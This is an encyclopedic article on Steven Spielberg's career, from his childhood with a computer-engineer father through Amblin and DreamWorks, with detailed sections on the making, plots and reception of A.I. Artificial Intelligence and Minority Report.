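# Steven Spielberg's career and his films about technology

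## From home movies and television to Amblin and DreamWorks

Steven Spielberg (born 1946) is an American film director and producer. He has directed more than 35 features, which have earned almost $11 billion, more than any other director's. He has won the Academy Award for Best Director twice, founded the production company Amblin Entertainment, and co-founded the film studio DreamWorks. Most of his films have nothing to do with computers, but three are about an imagined technology: a robot child in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), arrest before the crime in *Minority Report* (2002), and a shared virtual world in *Ready Player One* (2018). He was 54 when the first of these came out and had been directing for thirty years. He had grown up with a father who designed computers.

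### Home movies and a father's computers

The family moved for the father's jobs, from Cincinnati to New Jersey in 1952 and to Phoenix, Arizona, in 1957. Arnold Spielberg (1917–2020) was an electrical engineer who entered computing when the field had few people. He worked on missile circuits and then computers at the electronics firm RCA, and Dalton (2020), in *Computer pioneer Arnold Spielberg, Steven Spielberg's dad, dies at 103*, credits him with a part in the first computerized cash register. He joined General Electric (GE) in 1955.

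*Computer Pioneer Arnold Spielberg Dies At 103* (Kellner, 2020) includes an interview in which Arnold explained what he built there. Each of the first computers did one job, and engineers wired its program into the hardware. These computers collected readings from steel and paper mills and checked for defects. Another model, the GE-312, monitored a turbine for a Californian power company, but the engineers did not dare let it control the turbine because stops and starts could have damaged the machinery.

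The GE-225, which Arnold designed with his colleague Charles Propster in the late 1950s, was a business computer that stored its own software. It filled three racks, each two feet wide and seven feet tall, with air conditioning at the bottom to cool the circuits. Its main memory held between 8,000 and 16,000 words of 20 bits, or roughly 20 to 40 kilobytes. Another GE engineer built an interface that let 15 to 20 terminals share one machine. In 1964, staff and students at Dartmouth College used the college's GE-225 to write the first version of BASIC, the language in which many home computer owners later learned to program.

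Steven visited the factory as a boy. He told GE's magazine that the rooms were so bright they hurt his eyes, and that his father's explanation of the computer "was like Greek to me." He said he did not realize until the 1980s what his father's generation had made. In the family's statement after Arnold's death, he traced the PlayStation, the cell phone and the iPad back to his father "and a team of geniuses," a tribute that leaves out many other engineers. Arnold, who also remembered the visit, had tried to interest his son in engineering and was disappointed at first that "his heart was in movies." So Spielberg grew up near computers without learning how they worked. The family also had science fiction in the house. Neighbors had given Arnold a copy of *Astounding Stories* when he was young, and he still subscribed in his late nineties.

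As a boy, Spielberg learned to use his father's 8 mm movie camera. At 12 he filmed a staged crash between his toy trains, and found that he could cut the footage in different ways and watch the wreck as often as he liked. A nine-minute Western earned him a Boy Scout merit badge in photography, and a 40-minute war film with a cast of classmates won a statewide prize. He made fifteen to twenty of these films and then, at 16, a science fiction feature, *Firelight*, about aliens landing on Earth. His father, Arnold, paid for most of it and built the special effects, though Dalton quotes him as later saying that "the ideas were always his own." A local theater showed *Firelight* for one evening in 1964, and it took in $501 on a budget of $500.

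### Amblin' and the Universal contract

By his own account, Spielberg got into Universal Studios by jumping off the tour bus and hiding in a bathroom until it left. Chuck Silvers, who ran the studio's library, liked the story and gave him a three-day pass. On the fourth day Spielberg came back without a pass, the guard at the gate waved him in, and he spent the summer there as an unofficial apprentice. The University of Southern California's film school turned him down because of his grades, so he enrolled at California State University, Long Beach.

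It was a short film that got him a job. *Amblin'* (1968) lasts 26 minutes and has no spoken dialogue. A young man with a guitar case and a young woman hitchhike across the Mojave Desert to the Pacific and become lovers on the way. At the beach she opens the case and finds a suit, a tie, mouthwash and a roll of toilet paper, and she leaves without him. Denis Hoffman, who wanted to become a producer, put up most of the $15,000 budget on hard terms: Spielberg directed for nothing, and promised to direct one more script of Hoffman's choosing within ten years. (He bought his way out of that promise in 1977 for $30,000.)

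*Amblin'* was the first film Spielberg completed on 35 mm, the format professionals used. After seeing it, Sidney Sheinberg, then vice-president of production at Universal's television arm, offered him a seven-year directing contract. Spielberg dropped out of college to accept it and became the youngest director to sign a long-term deal with a major Hollywood studio.

Under the contract, he worked in television. His first assignment was "Eyes" (1969), a segment of the pilot for *Night Gallery*, an anthology of eerie tales by Rod Serling. Its star, Joan Crawford, at first doubted him because he was so inexperienced, but she changed her mind. For a later segment, he staged about ten minutes of action across four sets in a single shot, which appalled the executives who watched the footage the next day. He also directed "Murder by the Book" (1971), the first regular episode of the detective series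 *Columbo*.

*Duel* (1971), his first feature-length film for Universal, began as a television movie. Richard Matheson adapted it from his own short story, in which a tanker truck chases a traveling salesman along a desert highway. The trucker's face never appears, so for most of the film the truck itself seems to be the pursuer. *Steven Spielberg goes home* (Robson, 2026) describes the film as a face-off between two men, which fits the plot, but Spielberg called it "Godzilla vs. Bambi." Reviews were good enough that Universal had him shoot extra scenes and released a longer version in cinemas.

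### Jaws, Close Encounters and E.T.

*The Sugarland Express* (1974), his first film made for theaters, is another chase film. A woman and her husband, an escaped convict, kidnap a policeman and drive across Texas to get their child back from foster parents. It won the screenplay prize at Cannes but did poorly at the box office. It was his first film with the composer John Williams, who has scored most of his films since.

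*Jaws* (1975) made Spielberg famous. A great white shark attacks swimmers at a beach resort, and a police chief, a scientist and a shark hunter go to sea to kill it. Spielberg insisted on filming on the open ocean, where the mechanical shark kept breaking down, and the schedule overran by a hundred days. Universal threatened to cancel the production. Without a working shark, he had to suggest the animal with a fin, a floating barrel or Williams's music, and he has said the breakdowns made the film better. *Jaws* set a box-office record in the United States. Robson groups it with the two films before it as stories of a struggle for survival, each more ambitious than the last.

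Spielberg returned to the idea of *Firelight* in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (1977), which he wrote and directed. An electrical lineman becomes obsessed with a UFO he has seen, and at the end scientists and aliens communicate in musical tones, which the scientists play on a synthesizer linked to a computer. Spielberg's mother was a concert pianist, and his father worked with computers. Some twenty years later, the television interviewer James Lipton pointed out that the scene combines their trades, and Spielberg said he had not noticed this before. The exchange is about the best evidence of his father's influence on the early films, and it suggests that the influence was not deliberate.

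The war comedy *1941* (1979) failed with critics. *Raiders of the Lost Ark* (1981), from a story by George Lucas and Philip Kaufman, was a hit and began the Indiana Jones series. *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* (1982) is about a lonely boy who hides a stranded alien and helps it get home. Spielberg worked without storyboards (drawings of the planned shots) and filmed roughly in story order, so that the child actors' attachment to the puppet would grow as it does on screen. Dalton connects the film with the divorce of Spielberg's parents in 1965. *E.T.* grossed about $700 million worldwide, more than any earlier film.

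### Amblin and the work of a producer

Some accounts date Amblin to 1975 and others to 1980. In 1975, the year of *Jaws*, Spielberg set up a company under that name for his own projects. In 1980 he and the producers Kathleen Kennedy and Frank Marshall founded the larger production company that became Amblin Entertainment. Both companies took their name from his 1968 short. Amblin Entertainment's logo shows a boy on a flying bicycle crossing the moon, an image from *E.T.*

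A production company like Amblin finds or commissions stories, hires writers and directors, and oversees a film through shooting and editing. A studio usually supplies most of the money and distributes the film. Spielberg's role varied. He was a producer and one of the writers of *Poltergeist* (1982), which Tobe Hooper directed. On *Gremlins* (1984), *Back to the Future* (1985) and *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* (1988), he was an executive producer, the usual credit for someone who backs or oversees a film without directing it. An executive producer may work closely on the script or do little more than lend his or her name to help a younger director raise money, so the credit is weak evidence of what Spielberg thought about a film's subject.

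Producing let Spielberg work on far more films than he could have directed. He was producer or executive producer on nineteen between 1984 and 1990, and in the 1990s he added cartoon series such as *Animaniacs*.

As a director, he spent the same years trying to move away from the kind of film he was known for. He made two more Indiana Jones films, *Temple of Doom* (1984) and *The Last Crusade* (1989), and alternated them with adaptations of serious novels. *The Color Purple* (1985), from Alice Walker's book about Black women in the early twentieth-century South, received eleven Academy Award nominations and won none. *Empire of the Sun* (1987), from J. G. Ballard's novel about a British boy in a Japanese internment camp, did poorly at the box office. *Always* (1989), a romance among aerial firefighters, and *Hook* (1991), about a middle-aged Peter Pan, failed to impress most critics, and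 he said he felt "artistically stalled" in this period.

### 1993: Jurassic Park and Schindler's List

Two films that came out within six months of each other in 1993 changed both his standing and his methods.

*Jurassic Park*, based on Michael Crichton's novel, is about a businessman who has dinosaurs cloned for a wildlife park and loses control of them. Spielberg first planned to combine full-size mechanical dinosaurs with miniature models, which animators would move a little at a time between exposures. He dropped the miniatures after Industrial Light & Magic, the effects company George Lucas had founded, showed him a test of running dinosaurs made entirely by computer. In the finished film, Stan Winston's mechanical animals appear in most of the close shots, where an actor has to touch a dinosaur or hide from one a few feet away. Computer-generated imagery (CGI), meaning pictures made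 by computer and combined with filmed ones or used in their place, supplies the shots in which a whole animal walks, runs or hunts. CGI let Spielberg show his dinosaurs in daylight, whereas the broken mechanical shark in *Jaws* had forced him to keep it out of sight eighteen years earlier. The CGI lasts only a few minutes, but it persuaded the film industry that a computer could produce a living creature that audiences would accept beside real actors. The film overtook *E.T.* as the highest-grossing to that date.

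He was still supervising that work when he began shooting *Schindler's List* in Kraków on March 1, 1993. The film is about Oskar Schindler, a German businessman who saved some 1,100 Jews from the Holocaust. Spielberg had put it off for ten years because he did not feel mature enough to make it. It won seven Academy Awards, including Best Picture and his first for Best Director. He used his share of the profits to start what is now the USC Shoah Foundation, which has recorded the testimony of more than 50,000 survivors. Dalton reports that Spielberg's father, Arnold, worked on the foundation's archiving technology late in life.

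### DreamWorks and Amblin Partners

In October 1994 Spielberg, the former Disney executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and the music producer David Geffen announced a new studio, DreamWorks. It was to pay for and release its own films, which Amblin had always needed another studio to do. Films that DreamWorks made or co-produced won Best Picture three years in a row: *American Beauty* (1999), *Gladiator* (2000) and *A Beautiful Mind* (2001).

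Spielberg kept directing for other studios as well as his own. After *The Lost World: Jurassic Park* (1997), a sequel for Universal, he made *Amistad* (1997), about a revolt aboard a slave ship, which he later thought "became too much of a history lesson." *Saving Private Ryan* (1998), about a squad sent to bring one soldier home after the Normandy landings, drew on his father's war stories and won him his second Academy Award for directing. He wrote the script for *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) himself from a treatment, a prose summary of the story, that Stanley Kubrick had commissioned. *Minority Report* and *Catch Me If You Can*, a comedy about a young con man, came out in 2002. *The Terminal* (2004) is about a traveler stranded in an airport. In 2005 he released *War of the Worlds*, about a father fleeing an alien invasion with his children, and *Munich*, about Israeli agents who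 hunt the men behind the attack on the 1972 Olympics.

Independence proved expensive, and in December 2005 the partners agreed to sell DreamWorks to Viacom, the owner of Paramount Pictures, for about $1.6 billion including debt. The sale did not include the animation business, which had become a separate public company the year before. Spielberg did not get on with Paramount, and in 2008 he left with the DreamWorks name and new money from the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Disney then distributed the films. In December 2015 Spielberg, Reliance, Participant Media and Entertainment One formed Amblin Partners, which has since owned both the live-action DreamWorks name and Amblin, his older and smaller company. Its distributor is Universal, the studio that hired Spielberg in 1968.

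Many of Spielberg's later films are historical. *War Horse* (2011) is set in the First World War, *Lincoln* (2012) covers the passage of the amendment that abolished slavery, and *The Post* (2017) is about the newspapers that published secret papers on the Vietnam War. *Bridge of Spies* (2015), about a Cold War prisoner exchange, has a family connection, as his father, Arnold, was in Moscow in 1960 when the Soviets displayed the wreck of an American spy plane. Spielberg also directed a fourth Indiana Jones film (2008), the computer-animated *The Adventures of Tintin* (2011) with Peter Jackson as producer, *The BFG* (2016) and *Ready Player One* (2018). *West Side Story* (2021) was his first musical. *The Fabelmans* (2022) is a lightly disguised account of his own childhood, with an engineer father and a pianist mother. *Disclosure Day*, his return to aliens, opened in June 2026.

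This list follows no obvious plan, and Spielberg denies having one. He told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the films he directs are often the ones that "sneak up on me from behind." In *Spielberg says he has the same enthusiasm* (Carucci, 2026), he also compares himself to a chameleon that takes the shape of whatever it stands in front of.

### Honors and the planned Western

The main honors, apart from the prizes for single films, are these:

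| Year | Honor |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Irving G. Thalberg Memorial Award, the film academy's prize for producers |
| 1995 | American Film Institute Life Achievement Award |
| 2001 | Honorary British knighthood |
| 2006 | Kennedy Center Honor |
| 2009 | Cecil B. DeMille Award, from the organizers of the Golden Globes |
| 2015 | Presidential Medal of Freedom |
| 2024 | National Medal of Arts for 2023 |

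Spielberg has three Academy Awards, two for directing and one as a producer of *Schindler's List*. Artdaily's *MoMA to honor director Steven Spielberg at 2026 Film Benefit* (2026) lists nine nominations for Best Director and fourteen for Best Picture, a record for a producer. On February 1, 2026, he won a Grammy as a producer of *Music by John Williams*, a documentary about the composer. The award made him one of 22 people who have won an Emmy, a Grammy, an Oscar and a Tony.

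The Museum of Modern Art in New York honored Spielberg at its film benefit on November 12, 2026. According to Winkler (2026), in *Steven Spielberg Gets His MoMA Moment at the 2026 Film Benefit*, the museum had screened *The Sugarland Express* in its series for new directors in 1974, a year before *Jaws*, and Spielberg asked from the stage why it had waited so long to invite him back. He also chose six double features for the museum, one for each Sunday from November 1 to December 6. Each pairs one of his films with a film that influenced it, and the selection includes a new restoration of *Duel*, according to MoMA's *Sundays with Steven* (2026).

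Spielberg still chairs Amblin, and his next planned film is a Western. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2026, he said he was developing a Western with horses and guns but "no stereotypes," according to The Playlist's *Steven Spielberg Teases A “Kick-Ass” Western With “No Stereotypes”*. The details came out on November 23. Focus Features, a sister company of Universal, is developing the film from *The Heart in Winter*, a 2024 novel by the Irish writer Kevin Barry, according to *Steven Spielberg Teams With Paul Thomas Anderson on Western* (Welch, 2026). In the mining city of Butte, Montana, in 1891, a hard-drinking young poet falls in love with a mine captain's new bride, and the two ride west on a stolen horse. Jessie Buckley, Cillian Murphy and Mark Rylance will star.

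The screenwriter of Spielberg's Western is Paul Thomas Anderson, the director of *There Will Be Blood*, who has never before had a writing credit on another director's film. *Steven Spielberg Partners With Paul Thomas Anderson on Western* (Singer, 2026) calls it the first out-and-out Western of Spielberg's career, though he had earlier made Westerns on 8 mm film. He and Anderson prepared by watching dozens of Westerns together on 35 mm film. The release is planned for 2028, when Spielberg will be 81.

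## A.I. Artificial Intelligence (2001): a robot child made to love

*A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, the first of Spielberg's three films about an imagined technology, was Stanley Kubrick's idea. Kubrick (1928–1999), who made *2001: A Space Odyssey*, worked on it on and off for about twenty years but never started production. Its hero, David, is a robot in the form of an eleven-year-old boy. His manufacturer designed him to love one chosen person for as long as he exists.

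### Aldiss's story and Kubrick's writers

The British writer Brian Aldiss published the film's source, the short story "Supertoys Last All Summer Long," in *Harper's Bazaar* in December 1969. In an overcrowded future, couples need the state's permission to have a child. Monica Swinton cannot warm to her little boy, David, who writes her letters he never finishes and asks his robot teddy bear whether he is real. Then Monica wins permission to have a baby, and the reader learns that David is a machine. She tells her husband, Henry, that David has a speech malfunction and will have to go back to the factory.

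Kubrick seems to have bought the rights in 1982, though some sources put the purchase in the early 1970s. Tim Aldiss's *Brian Aldiss, Supertoys, and the Long Shadow of Kubrick’s A.I* summarizes a lecture by the Kubrick scholar Filippo Ulivieri, who dates the first approach to 1976 and the purchase to 1982. Melia's *The Post-Kubrickian*, which draws on Kubrick's archive, also gives 1982 and adds that Kubrick had just seen *E.T.*

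Kubrick wanted a modern *Pinocchio*, the story of a puppet who wants to be a real boy. Aldiss's drafts digressed (one brought in Russian intelligence), and Kubrick dropped him. Bob Shaw, another science fiction writer, lasted six weeks. In March 1990 Kubrick paid the English novelist Ian Watson $20,000 for a 12,000-word story. He rejected the story but liked Watson's approach and hired him by the week. In *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick*, Watson recalls eight months of writing scenes in the morning, faxing them at noon and defending them by telephone in the evening. When Kubrick said that the boy needed "some GI Joe character" to help him, Watson suggested a gigolo robot. Kubrick replied, "I guess we lost the kiddie market," but kept the idea.

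At the end of the year, Watson wrote up the plot as a 90-page treatment, which Kubrick lost more than once. Ulivieri finds that Kubrick rejected most of what Watson gave him. He kept the gigolo and the leap of two thousand years at the end. Arthur C. Clarke, who had written *2001* with Kubrick, tried a version in 1992, and Kubrick told him to tear it up. Sara Maitland, a novelist who reworks myths and fairy tales, took over in 1994 and left after about a year.

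Kubrick had given Watson *Pinocchio* and *Mind Children* (1988) at their first meeting. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would eventually replace it. Moravec became a technical consultant, and according to The Ringer's *From Kubrick to Spielberg* (2021), Kubrick persuaded him to send chapters of his next book before it was published. His influence is easiest to see in the ending, where machines have outlived people. The puppet in *Pinocchio* wants to become human, while *Mind Children* has humanity giving way to machines. *Kubrick, AI and the problem of Pinocchio*, a study of Kubrick's work with Watson and Maitland, concludes that he never resolved this conflict.

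### From Kubrick to Spielberg

Kubrick did not believe that a child actor could play David, and he filmed so slowly that a real boy would have grown visibly during the shoot. *Jurassic Park* gave him hope that a computer could create the character. He telephoned Spielberg after seeing the dinosaurs, according to The Philippine Star's *Regarding Stanley* (2001), and in November 1993 Warner Bros. announced *A.I.* as Kubrick's next film. But Kubrick disliked the early effects tests and balked at the cost. He also had the effects artist Chris Cunningham try to build a mechanical David, and Cunningham spent a year on one robot head. Jan Harlan, Kubrick's brother-in-law and producer, said the boy with the movable rubber face was "a total failure, it looked awful." Kubrick put the project aside and made *Eyes Wide Shut*.

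By then Kubrick had been discussing *A.I.* with Spielberg for about ten years. The two spoke every few weeks, and Spielberg kept a fax machine in a closet at home for Kubrick's messages. Accounts of when Kubrick offered him the film range from 1985 to 1995, and he may well have offered it more than once. Harlan remembered Kubrick laying out about 650 drawings and proposing that Spielberg direct while he produced. Kubrick thought the story was closer to Spielberg's sensibility than to his own. Bonnie Curtis, one of the film's producers, told The Ringer that Kubrick also wanted a big commercial success, which he felt he had never had. Spielberg had other films to make and persuaded Kubrick to keep the project.

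Kubrick died on March 7, 1999. *Steven Spielberg Abandoned The First Harry Potter Movie* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Spielberg recalling that Harlan and Kubrick's widow, Christiane, asked him at the funeral to take over. He gave up the first Harry Potter film. He also had a gap in his schedule because *Minority Report*, which he was already preparing, had to wait for its star, Tom Cruise. Instead of hiring another screenwriter, Spielberg shut himself in a room for a couple of weeks and wrote the script from the 90-page treatment. It was his first solo screenplay since *Close Encounters*.

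Spielberg also solved the problem of portraying the robot boy, David, by casting a human actor, 11-year-old Haley Joel Osment. Makeup artists gave Osment's skin a slight sheen, and he and his father had the idea that David should never blink.

Cynthia Breazeal, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advised the production on robotics. She had built Kismet, an aluminum head with large eyes and red rubber lips. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* describes it frowning at an empty workbench and raising its eyebrows when she sat down in front of it. MIT News' *MIT hosts event linked to artificial intelligence movie* (2001) reports that about 150 journalists came to the university that spring to meet Osment and hear Breazeal explain what real robots could do. The sociologist Sherry Turkle spoke about people's relationships with machines, and Rodney Brooks, who directed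 MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, spoke about acceptance and ethics.

### David as a product

In the film's 22nd century, the sea has flooded the coastal cities and governments restrict births. Humanoid robots, called mechas, do much of the work. The film opens with Professor Hobby of the company Cybertronics proposing to his staff a robot child that can love. He wants to sell it to couples who are not allowed to have children, but he also has a scientific aim. In the treatment, as Melia quotes it, he predicts that love will give robots "a kind of subconscious." Hobby has lost a son, and David, the robot child, has the son's face. When a colleague asks what responsibility a person would have toward a machine that loved them, Hobby doesn't answer her question and says instead that God made Adam to love him.

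Cybertronics gives the first David to Henry and Monica Swinton, whose son, Martin, lies in suspended animation with an incurable disease. Monica makes David love her through a procedure called imprinting, in which she touches the back of his neck and reads him a list of unrelated words. From then on he calls her Mommy. Imprinting is permanent, which appeals to buyers because the child will never grow up or turn away from them, but a family that no longer wants him must send him back to be destroyed.

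Martin unexpectedly recovers and comes home jealous. He talks David into cutting off a lock of Monica's hair while she sleeps, and the scissors poke her eye. At a pool party, one of Martin's friends pokes David with a knife. This triggers David's reflex to protect himself from damage, and he grabs Martin and begs to be kept safe. They fall into the pool and sink, and Martin nearly drowns because the reflex has no safeguard for the person David clings to. Henry has good reason to be afraid of David, even though David means no harm.

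Henry wants to return David to the factory, where he would be destroyed. Monica sets out to take him there but cannot go through with it, and abandons him in a forest with Teddy, the robot bear. David cannot stop loving her or acting on that love. The treatment was crueler because in it, Melia found, Monica tells David that he may come home once he is a real boy. Spielberg cut this false promise, so in the film David works out for himself, from *Pinocchio*, that his mother will love him if the Blue Fairy makes him real.

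Next, showmen capture David for the Flesh Fair, where a crowd watches them destroy unwanted mechas with acid and fire. Spielberg hired amputees and fitted them with robot limbs that could come off on camera. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two directors* compares the scene to a Roman arena and the treatment of the mechas to racism. When David's turn comes, he pleads for his life, and the crowd turns on the showmen. He is saved by the lifelike design that Cybertronics gave him to appeal to parents. The crowd shows no mercy to the older mechas, which look like machines, though it knows no more about David's mind than about theirs.

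David escapes with Gigolo Joe, a mecha prostitute on the run after a man framed him for murder. A question-answering machine called Dr. Know directs them to the ruins of Manhattan, but Hobby's team has planted the clue to bring David back. There he meets a second David and smashes him to pieces, shouting that he is David. Hobby is delighted because he thinks the journey proves that a robot can desire something and pursue it unprompted. Then David finds rows of identical boys, and a female version named Darlene, boxed for shipping. David, who believed he was the only one, lets himself drop from the skyscraper into the sea.

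David ends up trapped underwater at Coney Island in front of a statue of the Blue Fairy, and he keeps asking it to make him real until his power runs out. Two thousand years later, humanity is extinct. Slender, advanced mechas, which many viewers took for aliens, dig him out of the ice and treasure him because he knew living people. They recreate Monica from the lock of hair, which Teddy has kept, but she can live for only one day. She and David spend it playing and talking, she tells him that she has always loved him, and she falls asleep for good. The mechas mean this kindly, but the new Monica is in something like David's original position, since they made her to meet someone else's need and David is not allowed to tell her what she is.

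### Does David love, and what do people owe him?

Osment remembers Spielberg describing the film as mostly about "your responsibility to intelligence." Sam Robards, who played Henry, did not find the story heartbreaking, telling The Ringer that David "still was a piece of machinery."

A fair amount of the plot counts against Robards's view. David forms a plan that no one gave him. He is jealous, he despairs, and he keeps hoping long after hope could help him. Hobby counts all this as proof. But Cybertronics built the attachment and then steered the journey, and a machine designed to seek one woman's love no matter what would do the same whether or not it felt anything. At the end, a narrator says that David fell asleep and dreamed for the first time. This settles little, because Ben Kingsley voices both the narrator and one of the future mechas, so the narrator may be another machine.

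The casting matters more than any of these clues, because viewers see a human child's face and respond as they would to any child's, much as the crowd does at the Flesh Fair. Kubrick's rubber boy would have left them in more doubt, though even Kismet, a far less lifelike robot, looked lonely to a reporter. The film shows David behaving as if he loves Monica and makes his love hard to doubt, but it does not show that he feels it.

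Melia points out that imprinting compels David to love "without choice." That is a serious charge against Cybertronics, but it doesn't make his love false, because small children don't choose whom they attach themselves to either.

Some of the obligations do not depend on whether David can suffer. Cybertronics owed the Swintons a robot child that would not drag their son underwater. Monica started the imprinting herself, knowing that it was permanent, and if there was a real chance that David could suffer, she owed him more than being left in a forest with a teddy bear. The company is more to blame than she is, because it made something that rejection might hurt and gave it to a grieving woman as a trial.

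### Who wrote the ending?

Many critics assumed that Kubrick would have left David under the sea, and that Spielberg added the reunion with Monica because he could not bear an unhappy ending. Watson replied in a 2010 interview with Eckleburg that the last 20 minutes were "exactly what I wrote for Stanley and exactly what he wanted." He also did not find them sentimental, since David gets one day with his mother and then never sees her again.

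Watson was defending his own work, but Maitland, who hated the ending, supports his account. She had wanted the film to end when David hears his mother's voice. Kubrick insisted that the robots could bring Monica back for only one day, and that David should watch her fade away. Maitland told him that a story cannot have "an achieved quest and no reward." Melia, however, read an 89-page treatment, dated 1996, that Kubrick had sent to Spielberg and Spielberg had returned with notes. In that version, David's love works a miracle and Monica stays with him for eternity, which suggests that Kubrick considered a softer ending than the one Spielberg filmed.

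Spielberg went further in 2002, when he told the critic Joe Leydon that the sweetest parts of the film were Kubrick's and that the dark middle, including the Flesh Fair, was his own. His claim about the dark middle is only partly right. In a 2012 postscript to his memoir, Watson says he wrote several versions of the Flesh Fair for Kubrick, who rejected them, and that he then forgot about them. Spielberg found them among the papers and put the scene back.

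The charge therefore fails on plot, but it has more force on tone. SlashFilm's *Steven Spielberg's Divisive Ending For A.I. Artificial Intelligence* reports that Aldiss admired the film but called the ending "overly sympathetic." The tender performances and John Williams's piano lullaby are Spielberg's choices. Kubrick might never have made the film, but if he had, he might have shot the same events far more coldly.

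### Reception and the 2026 reassessment

*A.I.* opened on June 29, 2001, and grossed $235.9 million worldwide on a budget of $90–100 million. Only $78.6 million came from the United States and Canada, barely more than from Japan. American audiences gave it a C+ in CinemaScore's survey, a poor grade for a Spielberg film. It received Academy Award nominations for its visual effects and Williams's score but won neither.

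Critics disagreed over whether Kubrick and Spielberg belonged together. A. O. Scott of *The New York Times* called the film Spielberg's best fairy tale, while Mick LaSalle of the *San Francisco Chronicle* called the combination "a coupling from hell." Rosenbaum (2001), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, considered it a masterpiece. Adrian Martin finds the film most exciting where the split between the two directors shows. The film's reputation has improved since. Roger Ebert, who gave it three stars out of four in 2001, added it to his list of great movies ten years later, and the BBC's Mark Kermode apologized to Spielberg in 2013 for misjudging it.

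Around the film's 25th anniversary, some writers found it newly relevant. Spilde (2026), in *Steven Spielberg's "A.I. Artificial Intelligence" foretold our solitude*, calls it far more prescient now than it seemed at the time and connects it with ChatGPT. El Imparcial's *Recibió 2 nominaciones al Oscar y se puede ver en Netflix* (2026) also finds parallels in today's attachments to machines. Grebey (2026), in *Spielberg and Kubrick’s Sensibilities Horribly and Beautifully Merge in This Sci-Fi Masterpiece*, writes mainly about the ending, but he also describes David as partly a son to Monica and partly "a therapeutic tool," with no clear line between the two, which applies well to chatbots.

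The comparison holds for the buyer's side of the story. A company sells affection to someone who is lonely or grieving, and the customer responds to a convincing manner without knowing what, if anything, lies behind it. In Aldiss's 1969 story, Henry already works for a firm that expects its artificial people to cure loneliness.

The comparison with chatbots is much weaker on David's side. He has a body and one mother, and his love for her can never change, whereas a chatbot talks to many people at once and its maker can alter or withdraw it overnight. The film also reverses the usual worry about chatbots, which is that a person will become attached to a product that cannot return the feeling, or will lose it when the company changes it. Monica is never in that danger. She gets her son back and drives away, leaving David alone.

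## Minority Report (2002): arrest before the crime

*Minority Report* came out a year after *A.I.* It is set in and around Washington, D.C., in 2054, where a police unit called Precrime arrests people for murders they have not yet committed. Tom Cruise plays the unit's chief, John Anderton, who trusts the system completely until it predicts that he will commit a murder.

### From Dick's story to Spielberg's film

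Philip K. Dick published "The Minority Report" in the magazine *Fantastic Universe* in 1956. His Anderton is a bald, aging official who founded Precrime. Machines turn the constant babble of three mutants who can see the future into punched cards that name future criminals and their victims. One card names Anderton as the murderer of Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. Kaplan wants to discredit Precrime and win back power for the army. He gets hold of a report that Anderton will not kill him, and plans to read it to a crowd as proof that Precrime locks up innocent people. Anderton saves the system by shooting Kaplan, then goes into exile.

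The writer and producer Gary Goldman optioned the story in 1992 and helped turn it into a sequel to *Total Recall*, another Dick adaptation, but the production company went bankrupt. In 1997 the novelist Jon Cohen wrote a new script for the director Jan de Bont. Cruise read it and passed it to Spielberg. Spielberg took a share of the takings instead of a salary and made Cruise do the same. Scott Frank then rewrote the script while Cruise finished *Mission: Impossible 2* and Spielberg made *A.I.* They shot the film between March and July 2001.

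Spielberg admitted that most of the film is not in Dick's story. Dick's Anderton is married and has no children, but in the film he has lost his six-year-old son to an abductor, his wife has left him, and he takes drugs and watches holograms of the boy at night. His grief explains why he needs Precrime to work. The film drops the general's plot and makes Precrime's director, Lamar Burgess, the villain. Dick's story ends with Anderton committing a murder to keep Precrime going, but in the film he refuses to commit one and brings Precrime down.

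### The 1999 meeting

In 1999, before the script was finished, Spielberg invited fifteen experts to a Santa Monica hotel for three days to work out what life in 2054 might be like. Peter Schwartz and Stewart Brand of Global Business Network, a consultancy that helped companies plan for possible futures, assembled the group. MIT News' *MIT grad directs Spielberg in the science of moviemaking* lists among the guests the novelist Douglas Coupland, the urban planner Peter Calthorpe, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, and two MIT professors, Neil Gershenfeld of the Media Lab and William Mitchell, the dean of architecture. Joel Garreau, a journalist who wrote about cities, also attended.

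Schwartz wanted to give audiences new pictures of the future. In Wired's *Inside Minority Report’s “Idea Summit,” Visionaries Saw the Future* (2012), he recalls that until then people had only *Blade Runner* or *2001* to refer to. In Salon's *Will the future really look like "Minority Report"?* (2002), Harald Belker, who designed the film's vehicles, says the experts went into great detail on medicine, architecture and rising seas, but he thought audiences would not have believed much of it, so the filmmakers had to hold back.

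In *A Minority within the Minority*, Lanier writes that the film restyled demonstrations he had already built of advertisements that incorporate passers-by and of gloves for controlling a computer. He also believes he suggested that criminals might gouge out eyeballs to fool iris scanners. In the film, Anderton has his eyes replaced and carries the old ones in a bag to open doors. Lanier adds that real scanners could already tell whether an eye was alive. He credits Gershenfeld with most of the influence on the transport system, in which magnetically levitated cars run along roads and up the sides of buildings.

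Lanier was disappointed that the film didn't show people using technology to make things for one another, and he complains that only the "least noble" of his ideas made it into the film. The characters either put up with machines that sell to them or, like Anderton, control machines that watch others. According to the NZ Herald, the experts overwhelmingly predicted a loss of privacy, which may be why the film shows so much of it.

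Other guests found that the story came first. *Precog visions* (Glenhaber and Sridharan, 2025) reports that Mitchell and Calthorpe could not talk Spielberg out of a Washington full of 1950s-style towers. Garreau concluded that no future was acceptable "if it got in the way of the chase scenes." He also asked why the film showed so few Black people in a city whose population was almost half African American.

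Alex McDowell, the production designer, had to combine all this into one coherent setting. He wrote and kept revising an 80-page guide, the "2054 bible," which covered politics, the economics of different social classes, architecture and gadgets. According to the guide, cities had grown upward into towers so that the land around them could turn green again. Dozens of designers worked from the guide. Much of their work, such as flying robots that jostle to film crime scenes for television, never appeared in the film.

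### Underkoffler's gesture display

The film's best-known device originated outside the meeting. McDowell and the prop master, Jerry Moss, found John Underkoffler on a tour of the MIT Media Lab, where he had just finished a doctorate, and hired him as science adviser. At MIT he had worked on the Luminous Room, a project to fit a room with displays that would both show and capture information.

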